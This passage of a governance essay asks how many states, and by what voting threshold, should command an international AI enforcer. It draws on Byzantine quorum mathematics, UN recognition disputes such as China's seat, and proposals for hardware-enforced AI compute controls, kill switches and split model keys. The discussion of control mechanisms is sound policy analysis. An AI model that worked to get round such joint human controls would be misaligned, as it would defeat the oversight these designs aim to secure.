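A higher threshold can rule this out. Suppose that up to f voters may support both sides, because someone has bribed them or hacked their systems or because they are hedging. The other voters approve only one claimant in each round of voting, though they can change their minds in a later round. The limits follow in three steps:

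1. Two groups of k voters fill 2k places from a list of only n names, so they share at least 2k − n members. If 2k − n is greater than f, at least one shared member would have to be a voter who never supports both sides. That is a contradiction, so two rivals cannot both win approval.
2. The f unreliable voters might also refuse to vote. The others can still decide without them only if k is at most n − f.
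3. The first condition means that 2k is greater than n + f, and the second that 2k is at most 2n − 2f. Both can hold only if n is greater than 3f, so there must be at least 3f + 1 voters.

Malkhi and Reiter (1998) proved this bound in *Byzantine quorum systems* for data copied across several computers, some of which might break down or send false answers. The smallest threshold that works is (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up.

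| Voters (n) | Unreliable voters (f) | Threshold (k) | Smallest overlap (2k − n) | Could both rivals win? | Could the others decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes, 7 remain |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | No | Yes, 7 remain |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 6 | No | No, only 7 remain |
| 193 | 64 | 129 | 65 | No | Yes, 129 remain |

With ten voters and a threshold of six, three double-dealers can get both claimants approved if each claimant also has three honest supporters. With a threshold of seven, each claimant would need four honest supporters, or eight in all, and there are only seven honest voters. The last row uses the UN's 193 members. With a 65th unreliable state, no threshold would work, because preventing a double approval would take a threshold of 130 votes and only 128 reliable states would remain.

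These figures assume that signatures protect the records from tampering. Without signatures, Malkhi and Reiter require more than 4f members, which would cut the number of unreliable states the system can tolerate from 64 to 48. They also show that when members may fail in groups, a workable system exists only if no three of the groups that might fail together include every member. A council made up of three blocs, any one of which might cheat, therefore cannot both rule out a double approval and guarantee that it can reach a decision.

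The mathematics guarantees less for governments than for computers. A database server stores any valid record it receives, but states disagree about questions such as who governs Venezuela. If three of ten voters refuse to take part, the other seven must be unanimous to reach the threshold, so one honest dissenter can block a decision. The bound guarantees only that cheats alone cannot block a decision that everyone else wants.

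### Guaidó's sixty votes

By July 2019, close to 60 states had recognized Juan Guaidó, fewer than half of the 129 that this rule would require. Nicolás Maduro might also have fallen short. If every other UN member had voted for him, he would have had about 133 votes, so a handful of abstentions would have left Venezuela with no approved government.

The outcome would have depended heavily on whether silence counted as consent. Almost no state objected when a UN conference seated Maduro's delegate in March 2019, so counting silence would have put him far above the threshold. If states had to cast a signed vote, neither man might have reached it.

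A threshold of 129 states is high even for disputes that the General Assembly settled easily. In 2011, 107 states voted against delaying a decision on Libya's rebel council. That would have been 22 too few, because under a fixed threshold, being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting for the other side.

More importantly, a safe quorum keeps many judges but rules out a split verdict. Under a quorum, 60 judgments for Guaidó would have been counted, lost, and had no effect on the enforcer, whereas in 2019 each could take effect in the country that made it. Better drafting of the quorum rule would not fix this, because the condition that 2k − n exceed f exists to stop both sides from winning.

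States would still keep more influence than under a single AI judge. A claimant would have to persuade 129 of them instead of deceiving one system. Any 65 could block approval, but that is the only way states could use their disagreement.

### Copying a ledger and dividing a navy

Some shared systems let both sides of a dispute get their way. Ethereum is a ledger, kept on thousands of computers, that records who owns a digital currency called ether. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on the ledger, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. In July most participants adopted a software change that moved the ether to where the investors could reclaim it. A minority thought nobody should rewrite the ledger, even to undo a theft, and kept using the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic.

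The investors got their money back on one ledger, while whoever had taken it kept it on the other. Anyone who had owned ether before the split owned the same amount on both. Traders could price the two currencies differently, but neither group had to defeat the other to keep its own ledger.

This worked because a ledger is information, so people can easily copy it and run both copies side by side. Splitting the ledger doesn't duplicate anything outside it. If a token on Ethereum had represented a bar of gold in a vault, each ledger would have shown an owner for the bar after the split, but the vault's operator could have delivered it to only one of them.

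An enforcer's software could split as easily as Ethereum did, with one copy taking orders from each claimant, but its ships and aircraft couldn't be copied, so each would have to follow one version of the software. If the two versions gave contrary orders about the same border, two armed forces would face each other, much as Turkey and Egypt did over Libya in 2020.

### When nobody reaches the threshold

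The higher the threshold, the more often voters will fail to reach it. With ten voters and a threshold of seven, any four can block a decision. Full consensus is even harder to reach. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia refused, at a conference in Geneva that November, to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. The delegates could go home after that failure, but an enforcer would still be guarding a border, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does when the voters can't agree.

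Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine the same problem for AI chips. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that refuses computations forbidden by an agreed set of rules. A group of approvers, probably major states, would have to sign every new set, which would expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months. If the approvers can't agree on the next set, the chips could lock down, continue under the old rules, or fall back on a restrictive baseline.

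**Keeping the old controller** provides continuity but gives him a reason to prolong the dispute. If replacing him takes seven of ten votes, four supporters can keep him in place indefinitely. An expiry date helps if some number of voters must renew his authority. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller fraction of approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules, so that one holdout couldn't shut everything down. But they warn that an approver might publicly sign strict new rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers.

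The overlap condition shows how an enforcer could run into the same trouble. If seven of ten voters can approve a new controller and six can extend the old one's term, the two groups may share only 7 + 6 − 10 = 3 members. If those three vote for both measures, both men will hold valid authority. Requiring seven votes for an extension would prevent this but bring back the deadlock. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting documents. They leave the details to further research.

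**Suspending the enforcer** keeps a usurper from using it, but standing aside isn't neutral, and it makes a blocking minority very powerful. In Aarne and Petrie's worst case, an approver finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips, then refuses to sign any update so that everyone else's chips lock down. A state with a large army might likewise withhold approval to suspend an enforcer that was holding it back. Aarne and Petrie also give the opposing argument that AI development could affect all of humanity, so perhaps it should stop whenever a major stakeholder withholds consent. That argument is more persuasive for research, which can wait, than for keeping the peace.

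**Doing only what all claimants accept** would let the enforcer continue useful work. Both sides in a civil war may want it to guard a nuclear reactor, for example. But anyone could paralyze it by claiming authority too, so the rule needs a test for who counts as a claimant. One possible test is to count only those with enough support to block a rival, which means four of ten voters or 65 of 193 states. Guaidó, with close to 60, would have narrowly failed.

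A fixed baseline requires no input from the claimants. Aarne and Petrie compare theirs to a bill of rights because it would always allow sufficiently small computations, but they expect it to be very difficult to build into early chips. For an enforcer, the baseline could be a short list of prohibitions that apply to everyone, such as a ban on nuclear launches. The enforcer would keep enforcing these during the dispute but take no new orders. This seems the least bad default for a narrow mandate, since neither claimant gains command by prolonging the dispute. It doesn't help where the rules depend on a government's consent.

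Designers could also lower the threshold over time. Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, once did this. According to *lit review of some international organisations*, important decisions required the American votes plus 12.5 percent from other members, but after 60 days the 12.5 percent fell to 8.5 percent. This gave the Europeans a say at first but eventually let the others proceed without them. A falling threshold would be riskier in a contest for control of an enforcer. With ten voters, a drop from seven to six would again allow three double-dealers to get both rivals approved, and a claimant who already had six votes would only need to wait.

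### Leaving more room for disagreement

The voters could use one threshold for starting an action and another for stopping it. Unlike orders to act, orders to stop can't contradict each other, so the groups that give stop orders need not overlap. The stopping threshold only has to be larger than f, the number of unreliable voters, so that they can't shut the enforcer down by themselves. With ten voters, three of them unreliable, seven would have to approve an intervention and four could halt it. Those four could then stop the enforcer from acting against the claimant they favored, but couldn't make it help him. If restarting took seven votes, they could also keep the enforcer switched off indefinitely.

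Voters could also approve the enforcer's individual acts instead of approving who controls it. Governments that disagreed about who was president of Libya might still have agreed that no foreign tanks should cross its borders. They could keep their different views on recognition and combine their votes only on what the enforcer did. This would be slower, since every large operation would need a new vote. Someone would also still have to give the smaller orders between votes.

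Regional enforcers would restore more of the present variety. West African states could choose the controller of one enforcer and Latin American states the controller of another, so a bad choice in one region would do less harm elsewhere. But each region would still reach a single verdict, and the losing claimant could get outside help only if a neighboring region's enforcer were allowed to cross the border. Allowing that could lead to two enforcers fighting over one country. The strongest state in a region might also dominate the vote, much as the United States dominated recognition in Central America a century ago. The regions would still need to share one set of rules for missiles that cross several of them in half an hour.

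Another design would require several AI systems to agree before any force was deployed. Each rival bloc could build and guard its own system. Aarne and Petrie describe a hardware version of this, in which every output passes through two processors, one made by each bloc, and the device locks if the outputs differ. Neither bloc has to trust the other's processor, and outside countries can trust the pair as long as the blocs don't collude. Both blocs would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs, which they might protect with nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

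Requiring matching outputs works well for checking a computation, which has one correct result. But two AI judges from opposed blocs would probably disagree in the same cases where states do, and the enforcer would then lock. Adding judges helps more with faults than with disagreement. Under the same rule that applies to states, four systems with a threshold of three could tolerate one faulty system, but three systems could not. This assumes that the four would not all make the same mistake.

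### Voting rules in recent proposals

Recent proposals for joint control are about developing advanced AI, not about a machine that polices countries, but they also need rules for who votes and how many votes are enough.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping work toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. New decisions would need consensus, and without it nothing would change. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Smaller runs above 10²² would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the limits alone, but the change would lapse after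 30 days unless the Council approved it.

If there are two voters and both must approve each decision, one dishonest voter can't get contradictory decisions approved, but one absent voter blocks every decision. Scher and colleagues can accept this because deadlock leaves in place the ban they want. An enforcer that had to act to keep the peace could not rely on deadlock this way. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, still presents the draft as a bilateral agreement for other countries to join later.

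The institute's earlier draft, in *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, had a council of 15 states with one vote each: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions needed a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the agency's director-general needed two-thirds. If that means ten votes, two rival directors could both win appointment only if at least five members voted for both. Under a simple majority of eight, one such member would be enough. In the later draft, Scher and colleagues argue that a council with fewer members can respond faster.

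Some proposals would build the votes into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several that would let a large training run begin only after all the required parties had signed for it. Aarne and Petrie also focus on unanimity among a few major states or blocs, although they consider a k-of-n vote as an alternative. They expect major states to insist on a veto, since the others might otherwise agree on rules that slowed a chip used mostly by one country. A state that didn't know whether it would be in the majority or the minority might still prefer a vote without vetoes.

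A body open to every country would start further from agreement. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed the convention in September 2026. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two months later a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections. The 79 votes were enough for the committee but 50 short of 129. The draft also didn't give anyone command of an enforcer.

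Plans for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles as earlier plans for atomic energy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). One of these obstacles was the veto. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed an international atomic authority whose punishments no state could veto. The Soviet Union, which expected to be outvoted, refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed.

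Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would avoid the problem by giving the strongest state most of the votes. Its model is Intelsat, where votes depended on how much each member used the system, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains. The United States would hold 52 percent of the new project, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would share 15 percent. Countries that followed the rules would get another 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

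The requirement for six of the nine founders could become the only restraint on the United States. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and those votes disappeared, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal leaves out the founders' condition.

Forethought also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt it. This threshold could work even with two unreliable founders. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centers, half of which would be in the United States. Any one leader could therefore stop an abuse, but a single reckless or captured government could also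 shut the project down.

When votes have different weights, the limit on unreliable voters applies to their share of the total vote, which must stay below one-third. The United States, with 52 percent, would exceed that by itself. A threshold high enough to keep two rival decisions from both passing when the United States backs each would be too high for the other members to reach without it. If two groups claimed to be the American government, whichever one cast its votes could settle most of the project's questions alone.

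## Who gets to vote when the voters' own standing is disputed

A quorum needs an agreed list of voters, but a list of states only partly settles who votes, because a state can vote only through its government. Suppose the UN's members voted on who governs Myanmar. Somebody would have to cast Afghanistan's vote, and both the Taliban and the fallen republic could claim the right to cast it. If the members voted on Afghanistan first, they would have the same problem with Myanmar's vote. The constitutive view of recognition, which holds that governments make other governments by recognizing them, is circular in the same way, because the recognizing governments must first have been recognized themselves.

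A few disputed seats among 193 will rarely change the result of a vote, but they can when the vote is close, especially if the same faction claims several of them.

### Voting on who may vote

Political theorists call a more general version of this the boundary problem, which Frederick Whelan set out in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983). A group has to exist before it can make decisions democratically. If people disagree about who belongs, they can't settle the matter by voting until they have decided who may vote on it, and that decision would need an electorate of its own. Whelan concluded that democratic procedure cannot set its own boundaries.

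If everyone affected by a decision is to vote on it, somebody must decide in advance who is affected. Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. He therefore argued for including everyone who might be affected by any decision the group could make, which is nearly everyone in the world. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2012), Sarah Song argued instead that the state should mark the boundary of the electorate, because people need a stable state to secure their equality as voters and the solidarity that democracy relies on.

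Goodin's conclusion seems extreme for a vote on a local road, but less so for a worldwide enforcer, whose orders could reach anyone. A vote of all the world's adults would also bypass their governments in principle, but someone in each country would have to register the voters and count the ballots, and in much of Myanmar that would be the army. Under Song's answer, states would vote instead, which again raises the question of who represents each state.

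Recognition disputes are easier than the boundary problem in one respect. Hardly anyone doubts that Myanmar is a state, and the dispute is only over who should cast its vote. Most of the electorate is therefore settled, and the solutions discussed below all depend on that.

### Nine seats, two of them disputed

A hypothetical council of nine countries needs five votes to make a decision. In two of the countries, the same two movements, the Greens and the Golds, each claim to be the government. The council must decide which movement to accept in both. Of the seven members with undisputed governments, four favor the Greens and three the Golds.

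If the Greens hold the two disputed seats when the vote begins, they win by six votes to three. If the Golds hold them, the Golds win by five to four. In both cases the electorate confirms its own membership, though nobody has cheated or changed their mind. Either faction can do this if the smaller group of settled supporters plus the disputed seats reaches the threshold, as it does here, where three plus two makes the required five.

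Barring members from voting on their own seats works when only one seat is disputed, but here the council would vote on the two seats one at a time, so the faction holding the second could vote on the first. If the Greens were seated, they would win each vote five to three. If the Golds were seated, each vote would tie four to four, leaving no majority to remove them.

### The seat of China

By the end of 1949 the Communists controlled mainland China, and the Nationalists held Taiwan and some smaller islands. Both claimed to govern the whole country. The UN Charter gives "the Republic of China" a permanent seat on the Security Council. That name identifies a state without specifying which government represents it, although the Nationalists also used it. In 1950 a draft before the General Assembly listed the "People's Republic of China" among the permanent members instead. The United Nations'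 *Article 23*, a digest of practice under that part of the Charter, reports that opponents objected that adding "People's" would change the Charter, and that the Assembly rejected the wording by 40 votes to 8, with 9 abstentions.

The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and the Nationalist delegate, T. F. Tsiang, held it in January 1950. On 10 January the Soviet delegate proposed excluding him. Tsiang ruled, as president, that the proposal should wait for a later meeting. When the Council debated it on 12 and 13 January, he handed the chair to Cuba under a rule that lets a president step aside from matters concerning his own country. He took the chair back after the proposal failed.

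Yugoslavia's delegate, Aleš Bebler, then moved that Tsiang's delegation should stop presiding. This time Tsiang did not step aside. The UN Security Council's *462nd Meeting* (1950) records that he defended placing the motion last on the agenda, voted against moving it up, then put the motion to the vote and voted against it. The Spectator's *China at U.N.O* (1950) complained that he had to rule on questions about himself and had not given up the chair. The complaint was unfair to him for 12 and 13 January but accurate for the 17th.

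The decisions of 10 January and 1 August below appear alongside the UN Security Council's *Resolution of 17 January 1950* (1950). That record lists only the members in the minority, but all eleven members voted, so Tsiang must have been in the majority of eight both times.

| Date in 1950 | President | What the Council voted on | Result | Tsiang's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Tsiang | Upholding his ruling that the Soviet proposal should wait | 8 for, 2 against, 1 abstention | For |
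| 13 January | Cuban delegate | Excluding Tsiang | 3 for, 6 against, 2 abstentions | Against |
| 17 January | Tsiang | Ending his delegation's turn as president | 1 for, 6 against, 3 abstentions | Against |
| 1 August | Soviet delegate | Overturning a ruling that Tsiang did not represent China | 8 for, 3 against | For |

The sitting claimant thus voted on his own standing all four times and chaired two of the votes. The Council needed seven votes to act, and all four results would have stood even if a delegate from Beijing had voted in his place. The closest was on 1 August, when the vote to overturn would have fallen from eight to seven.

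Tsiang also hoped to use China's veto. *The United States Representative at the United Nations (Austin) to the Secretary*, a secret telegram of 9 January 1950, reports what he told the American delegate, Warren Austin. Tsiang would advise his government to abstain if seven members, including the United States, had recognized the Communists. If seven members wanted him out and the United States was not one of them, he would veto his own removal. He might not have succeeded, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural questions and the British seemed to think his removal was one. In September, when the Council voted to invite a delegate from Beijing to a debate on Taiwan, Tsiang claimed a veto. Bebler argued at the UN Security Council's *Five Hundred and Seventh Meeting* (1950) that the invitation was procedural. The British president, Gladwyn Jebb, ruled the same way, and the invitation stood.

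The dispute also left the Council without its Soviet delegate, who walked out in January and stayed away until August. In his absence the Council authorized military action in support of South Korea, which he could have vetoed.

For a decade, the General Assembly put off deciding who should hold China's seat. In 1950 it let the Nationalists stay while a special committee studied the matter, but the committee made no recommendation. From 1951 to 1960 the Assembly voted each year to postpone proposals on the seat or not to consider them. When it took up the seat in 1961, it first decided that a change would be an "important question", which needs two-thirds of the votes. Under the Charter, a simple majority can add to the list of important questions, so an electorate whose membership was in dispute chose its own threshold. The Nationalist delegation voted in its own favor in all six votes on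 the threshold between 1961 and 1969 and in all eight on the seat. Most other governments voted on the threshold according to their position on the seat. Among the consistent supporters of Beijing, only Britain also consistently supported the two-thirds rule.

In 1965 the Assembly split 47 to 47 on seating Beijing, with 20 abstentions. The Nationalists' own vote against made it a tie. If a delegate from Beijing had held their seat and voted in favor, the count would have been 48 to 46. Under a simple majority, then, whichever claimant already held the seat would have kept it, as with the Greens and the Golds. But the Assembly had already voted, 56 to 49, to require a two-thirds majority, and neither count was close to that.

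Beijing won its first majority in 1970, by 51 to 49, but the two-thirds rule kept it out for another year. On 25 October 1971 the Assembly voted 59 to 55 against applying the rule again. The Nationalists walked out before the vote on the seat, which Beijing won by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions. That was just over two-thirds of the votes cast, although some delegations may have joined the winning side once a simple majority was enough.

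The resolution expelled Chiang Kai-shek's representatives from "the place which they unlawfully occupy" (quoted in Gunness and Lilly, 2021, *United Nations Credentials Committee*). If the Nationalists had occupied the seat unlawfully, the wrong people had been casting China's vote for years, on many subjects besides China. The Assembly did not reopen the decisions they had voted on.

### Fixing the list at a date

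The simplest way to stop the regress is to choose a date and let whoever held each seat on that date keep voting until the quorum decides otherwise. *Some Thoughts About Recognition* (1950), a comment in the American Journal of International Law, suggested a similar rule for China, under which all UN bodies might keep accepting the existing delegates until the Assembly accepted new ones. Tsiang had made a similar offer and told the Americans that he would not use his veto once the Assembly had decided.

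A fixed list lets voting begin at once, but it favors whoever was in office on the list's date. If that was the Golds, they keep both seats by five votes to four, although most of the undisputed members prefer the Greens. The choice of date can also decide the dispute, because a date before a coup favors the ousted government and a date after it favors the plotters. If the founders announced a future date, plotters would have a reason to seize power before then.

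The list of voters also goes out of date. The Nationalists held China's seat for more than two decades after losing the mainland. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from Cambodia's capital at the start of 1979, but their delegates kept the country's seat through the 1980s while their forces held only a foothold near the Thai border. This was partly inertia, but many governments were also refusing to reward an invasion.

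With digital signatures, the founders would also have to decide whether the list names governments or keys. If it names keys, soldiers who seize the device that holds a country's key can cast its vote. If it names governments, someone must judge which government is entitled to a replacement key.

### Leaving the disputed seats empty

Excluding the two disputed seats from the vote works very well in the nine-seat council. Seven members remain, so a majority is four, and the Greens win four to three regardless of who held the disputed seats before.

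In the spring of 1945, the founders of the UN could not agree which government should represent Poland at the San Francisco conference, so they met without Poland and left a space for its signature. Poland signed that October, after the great powers had accepted a new Polish government, and still counts as an original member. In 1997, the General Assembly left Cambodia's seat empty when Prince Ranariddh and Hun Sen had both sent credentials. Gunness and Lilly attribute this partly to a reluctance to influence the country's national reconciliation.

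Excluding countries whose own governments are disputed gives outsiders a reason to create disputes, which a fixed list does not. Suppose the Golds' friends set up rival governments in two of the four countries that support the Greens. If the council excludes those countries as well, the remaining members favor the Golds by three to two. The council would need a test for which challenges are serious, and its members would then fight over the test. The test could require a challenger to hold territory or to have won a recent election, but somebody would still have to decide whether the challenger had met that requirement.

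Exclusion also denies a country its vote because its leaders are fighting. That seems acceptable for a single decision about who governs it. But if the same council also approved the enforcer's interventions, the country most likely to face one would have no vote on it.

### Raising the threshold

A disputed seat affects a quorum in the same way as a voter who supports both sides, because it counts for one faction in one version of the electorate and for the other in the other version. The overlap condition for a safe quorum therefore needs only one more term. With n seats, a threshold of k, f unreliable voters and c disputed seats, two rivals cannot both win if

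2k − n > f + c

In the nine-seat council, with no double-dealers and two disputed seats, k must be at least six. The Greens can still reach six if they hold the disputed seats, but the Golds can get at most five.

If the Golds are already sitting, a threshold of six lets them stay without ever winning, because the Greens' four supporters are too few to vote them out. The threshold prevents two electorates from producing contrary verdicts, but the starting position still matters in a deadlock. If the council also used exclusion but kept the threshold at six of the original nine, the Greens would need six of the seven remaining votes instead of four.

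With the UN's 193 members and a threshold of 129, unreliable and disputed seats together must not exceed 64. Three disputed seats would reduce the number of unreliable seats allowed from 64 to 61, a small loss. The Assembly's experience with China suggests that choosing the threshold is the larger problem. Governments that vote on the threshold during a dispute will mostly choose whichever one helps their side, so the founders would have to set it before the first dispute and make it hard to change.

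### Asking an outsider

In January 1950, India's delegate, Benegal Rau, was seeking a neutral way of counting. He proposed that whenever members questioned the standing of a delegate's government, the president of the Security Council should first collect the views of all the other UN members, by telegraph if necessary. He compared this with a proposal to send such disputes to the International Court of Justice and deal with neither side until it ruled. He thought the Court would be slow, and that objective rules acceptable to every state might be hard to write.

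Rau's poll would have left out the country in dispute, removing the most obvious conflict of interest. But other governments in the poll might have had rivals too, and the Council, with Tsiang voting, would still have made the decision. The British delegation was considering a simpler rule, under which every UN body would seat the Communists once a majority of members had recognized them. The Council sent Rau's idea to a committee of experts, who said the Assembly should study it. The Assembly ended the year without adopting a test.

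Leaving the decision to the Court would have made the circularity a little less direct. The Assembly and the Security Council elect the Court's judges, so governments whose own standing is disputed can vote in those elections. But judges serve for nine years, so most would have taken office before a given dispute began, and governments find it harder to pick a judge for a case nobody has foreseen.

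A registrar with a narrower job, such as checking signatures, sometimes has to choose between rivals too. In September 1960 the Congo's president, Joseph Kasavubu, dismissed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, and parliament took Lumumba's side. A president or a prime minister can sign credentials, so each man could claim that power. The Credentials Committee refused to consider Lumumba's constitutional objection because doing so would have meant intervening in the Congo's domestic affairs. It accepted Kasavubu's delegates, so its refusal still settled the seat in his favor.

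A registrar applying a factual test would also need to use judgment. In the UN General Assembly's *Ad Hoc Political Committee 21st Meeting* (1950), Norway's delegate, Finn Moe, pointed out that even the British draft, which he thought came closest to a factual test, relied on phrases such as "the bulk of the population." Someone has to decide how many people that is and whether they really accept the government.

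When the US House of Representatives met in December 1839, two sets of men claimed five of New Jersey's seats, and those seats would decide which party controlled the House. The clerk, whose job was to call the roll until the members elected a Speaker, refused to call either set of names. After days of arguing over who could vote on the question, the members put John Quincy Adams in the chair.

### Letting each member choose whom to trust

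Stellar, a payments network, has no official list of voters. David Mazières described its method in *The Stellar Consensus Protocol* (2015). Each participant names one or more groups of others, called quorum slices, whose agreement would convince it. A quorum is a set of participants in which every member has at least one of its slices inside the set. Anyone may join, but a newcomer has no influence until others include it in their slices.

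In the nine-seat council, each member could then choose whether to listen to the Greens or the Golds. The Greens' four friends might trust one another and the Greens, and the Golds' three friends might trust one another and the Golds. That produces two quorums, one of six members and one of five, with no members in common, and each could approve its own faction. Mazières shows that the network is safe only if any two quorums still overlap after the misbehaving members are removed. The protocol can't create that overlap if the participants' choices about whom to trust don't provide it.

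This is close to how states recognize governments now. Each state decides whose judgment to rely on, so they can split into two camps. A payments network could split into two ledgers, as Ethereum did, but an enforcer would have to choose between two sets of orders. To do that, it would need its own slices specifying whose judgment to rely on, and whoever wrote them would still be deciding who gets to vote.

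Participants who are free to choose whom they rely on can also end up relying on the same few. In *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* (2019), Minjeong Kim, Yujin Kwon and Yongdae Kim found that the failure of two participants, both run by the Stellar Development Foundation, could stop the whole network. Stellar has changed since then, but governments might make similar choices. If most small states listed the same two or three powers in their slices, those powers would decide most disputes.

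### New countries and the power to amend the list

The number of votes also changes as the list of countries changes. The Soviet Union had three seats in the Assembly from the start, because Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own. *Some Thoughts About Recognition* notes that the UN considered all three sovereign states. If rival governments had emerged in Moscow, three votes might have depended on the outcome, much like the two seats claimed by the Greens and the Golds. After the Soviet Union broke up, the same territory had 15 seats by the end of 1992.

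Russia took over the Soviet Union's permanent seat on the UN Security Council without a vote. In December 1991, Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet membership, with the support of most of the other former republics. Serbia and Montenegro made a similar claim to Yugoslavia's seat, but in 1992 the General Assembly told them to apply as a new member, and they joined only in 2000. The outcomes depended largely on whether the other successor states objected.

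Each new member also makes a fixed threshold less safe. If ten countries joined the 193 and the threshold stayed at 129, the quorum could tolerate only 54 unreliable or disputed seats instead of 64. The threshold should therefore rise with the membership. Otherwise a bloc could divide friendly countries and get the parts admitted, which would give it more votes and weaken the protection against double approval.

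Joining the UN requires a recommendation from the Security Council, which any permanent member can veto, and a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. This makes it hard for the membership to grow suddenly, but it also lets existing voters choose new ones. The first voters were not chosen by a vote, as Whelan's argument would predict. In 1945, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China sent out invitations, mostly to countries that had declared war on Germany or Japan. An enforcer's founders would likewise have to draw up the first list of voters themselves, and a country they left out could fairly ask why it should be bound by the enforcer.

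Fixed lists, outside registrars and member-chosen trust move the circularity to the choice of date, the appointment of the registrar, or the enforcer's own slices. This can still help if the decision is then made before anyone knows who will gain from it. Exclusion and higher thresholds reduce the circularity because disputed seats then affect fewer outcomes. The founders could combine these methods by fixing the list and threshold in advance, excluding a seat only from votes on its own government and on other governments claimed by the same faction, and delaying any change to the list until the current dispute is over. With three disputed seats out of 193, that might be enough. If a bloc of 70 countries collapsed into rival governments at once, as parts of the Soviet bloc might have in 1991, the 123 settled members could not reach a threshold of 129 on their own, and the enforcer would have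 to fall back on whatever its founders had chosen for a deadlock.

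## Whether many judges are really independent

A quorum can stop two claimants from both winning control of an enforcer, but it can't ensure that the right one wins. One reason to ask 193 governments instead of a single machine is that the governments' mistakes might cancel out, though only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

### Why a majority can be better than its members

The classic argument for many judges is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It assumes a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct, and judges who each have the same chance, above one-half, of being right. It also assumes that the judges are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. Under these assumptions, adding judges makes the majority more reliable, and with enough of them it is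 almost certain to be right.

Suppose three judges are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right in 21.6 percent of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2 percent, so the majority is right in 64.8 percent. For any odd number of judges n, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = (n + 1)/2 to j = n

Here j is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose those j judges from n. With p at 60 percent, a majority of nine judges is right about 73 percent of the time and a majority of 193 about 99.8 percent. By this formula, a majority of foreign ministries would almost never back the wrong president, even if each ministry's judgment were mediocre.

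If independent judges are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, if clever forgeries left each judge right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of nine judges would be right in about 27 percent of cases, and a majority vote of 193 in about 0.2 percent.

The theorem concerns simple majorities, but the safe quorum of 129 states is much larger. If 193 independent judges were each right 60 percent of the time, the rightful claimant would average about 116 votes and reach 129 only about 3 percent of the time. His rival would almost never reach 129, so the usual result would be deadlock.

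Real judges also differ in skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a larger group can do worse than a smaller one if the added members are much less competent. A council of nine well-informed states might therefore judge more accurately than the whole UN, but someone would first have to identify those nine states.

### How many judges are 193 states?

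Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A secret ballot prevents governments from copying each other's votes, but they can all still read the same observers' report on an election. If the report is wrong, many of them will be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences common causes, and they include shared evidence, a shared language or a shared way of thinking.

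A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the damage. Let r be the average correlation between pairs of judges, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The average of n independent judgments has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance of a single judgment. Correlation raises it to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Asking how many independent judges would have the same variance gives the effective number:

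n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

An example with voting blocs shows why the formula makes sense. Suppose 192 states belong to three blocs of 64, each bloc always votes as one, and the blocs decide independently. Each state agrees perfectly with 63 of the other 191 and votes independently of the rest, so r is 63/191, or about 0.33. The formula then gives exactly three, the number of blocs.

| Number of judges | Effective number at r = 0.1 | Effective number at r = 0.3 |
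|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 193 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

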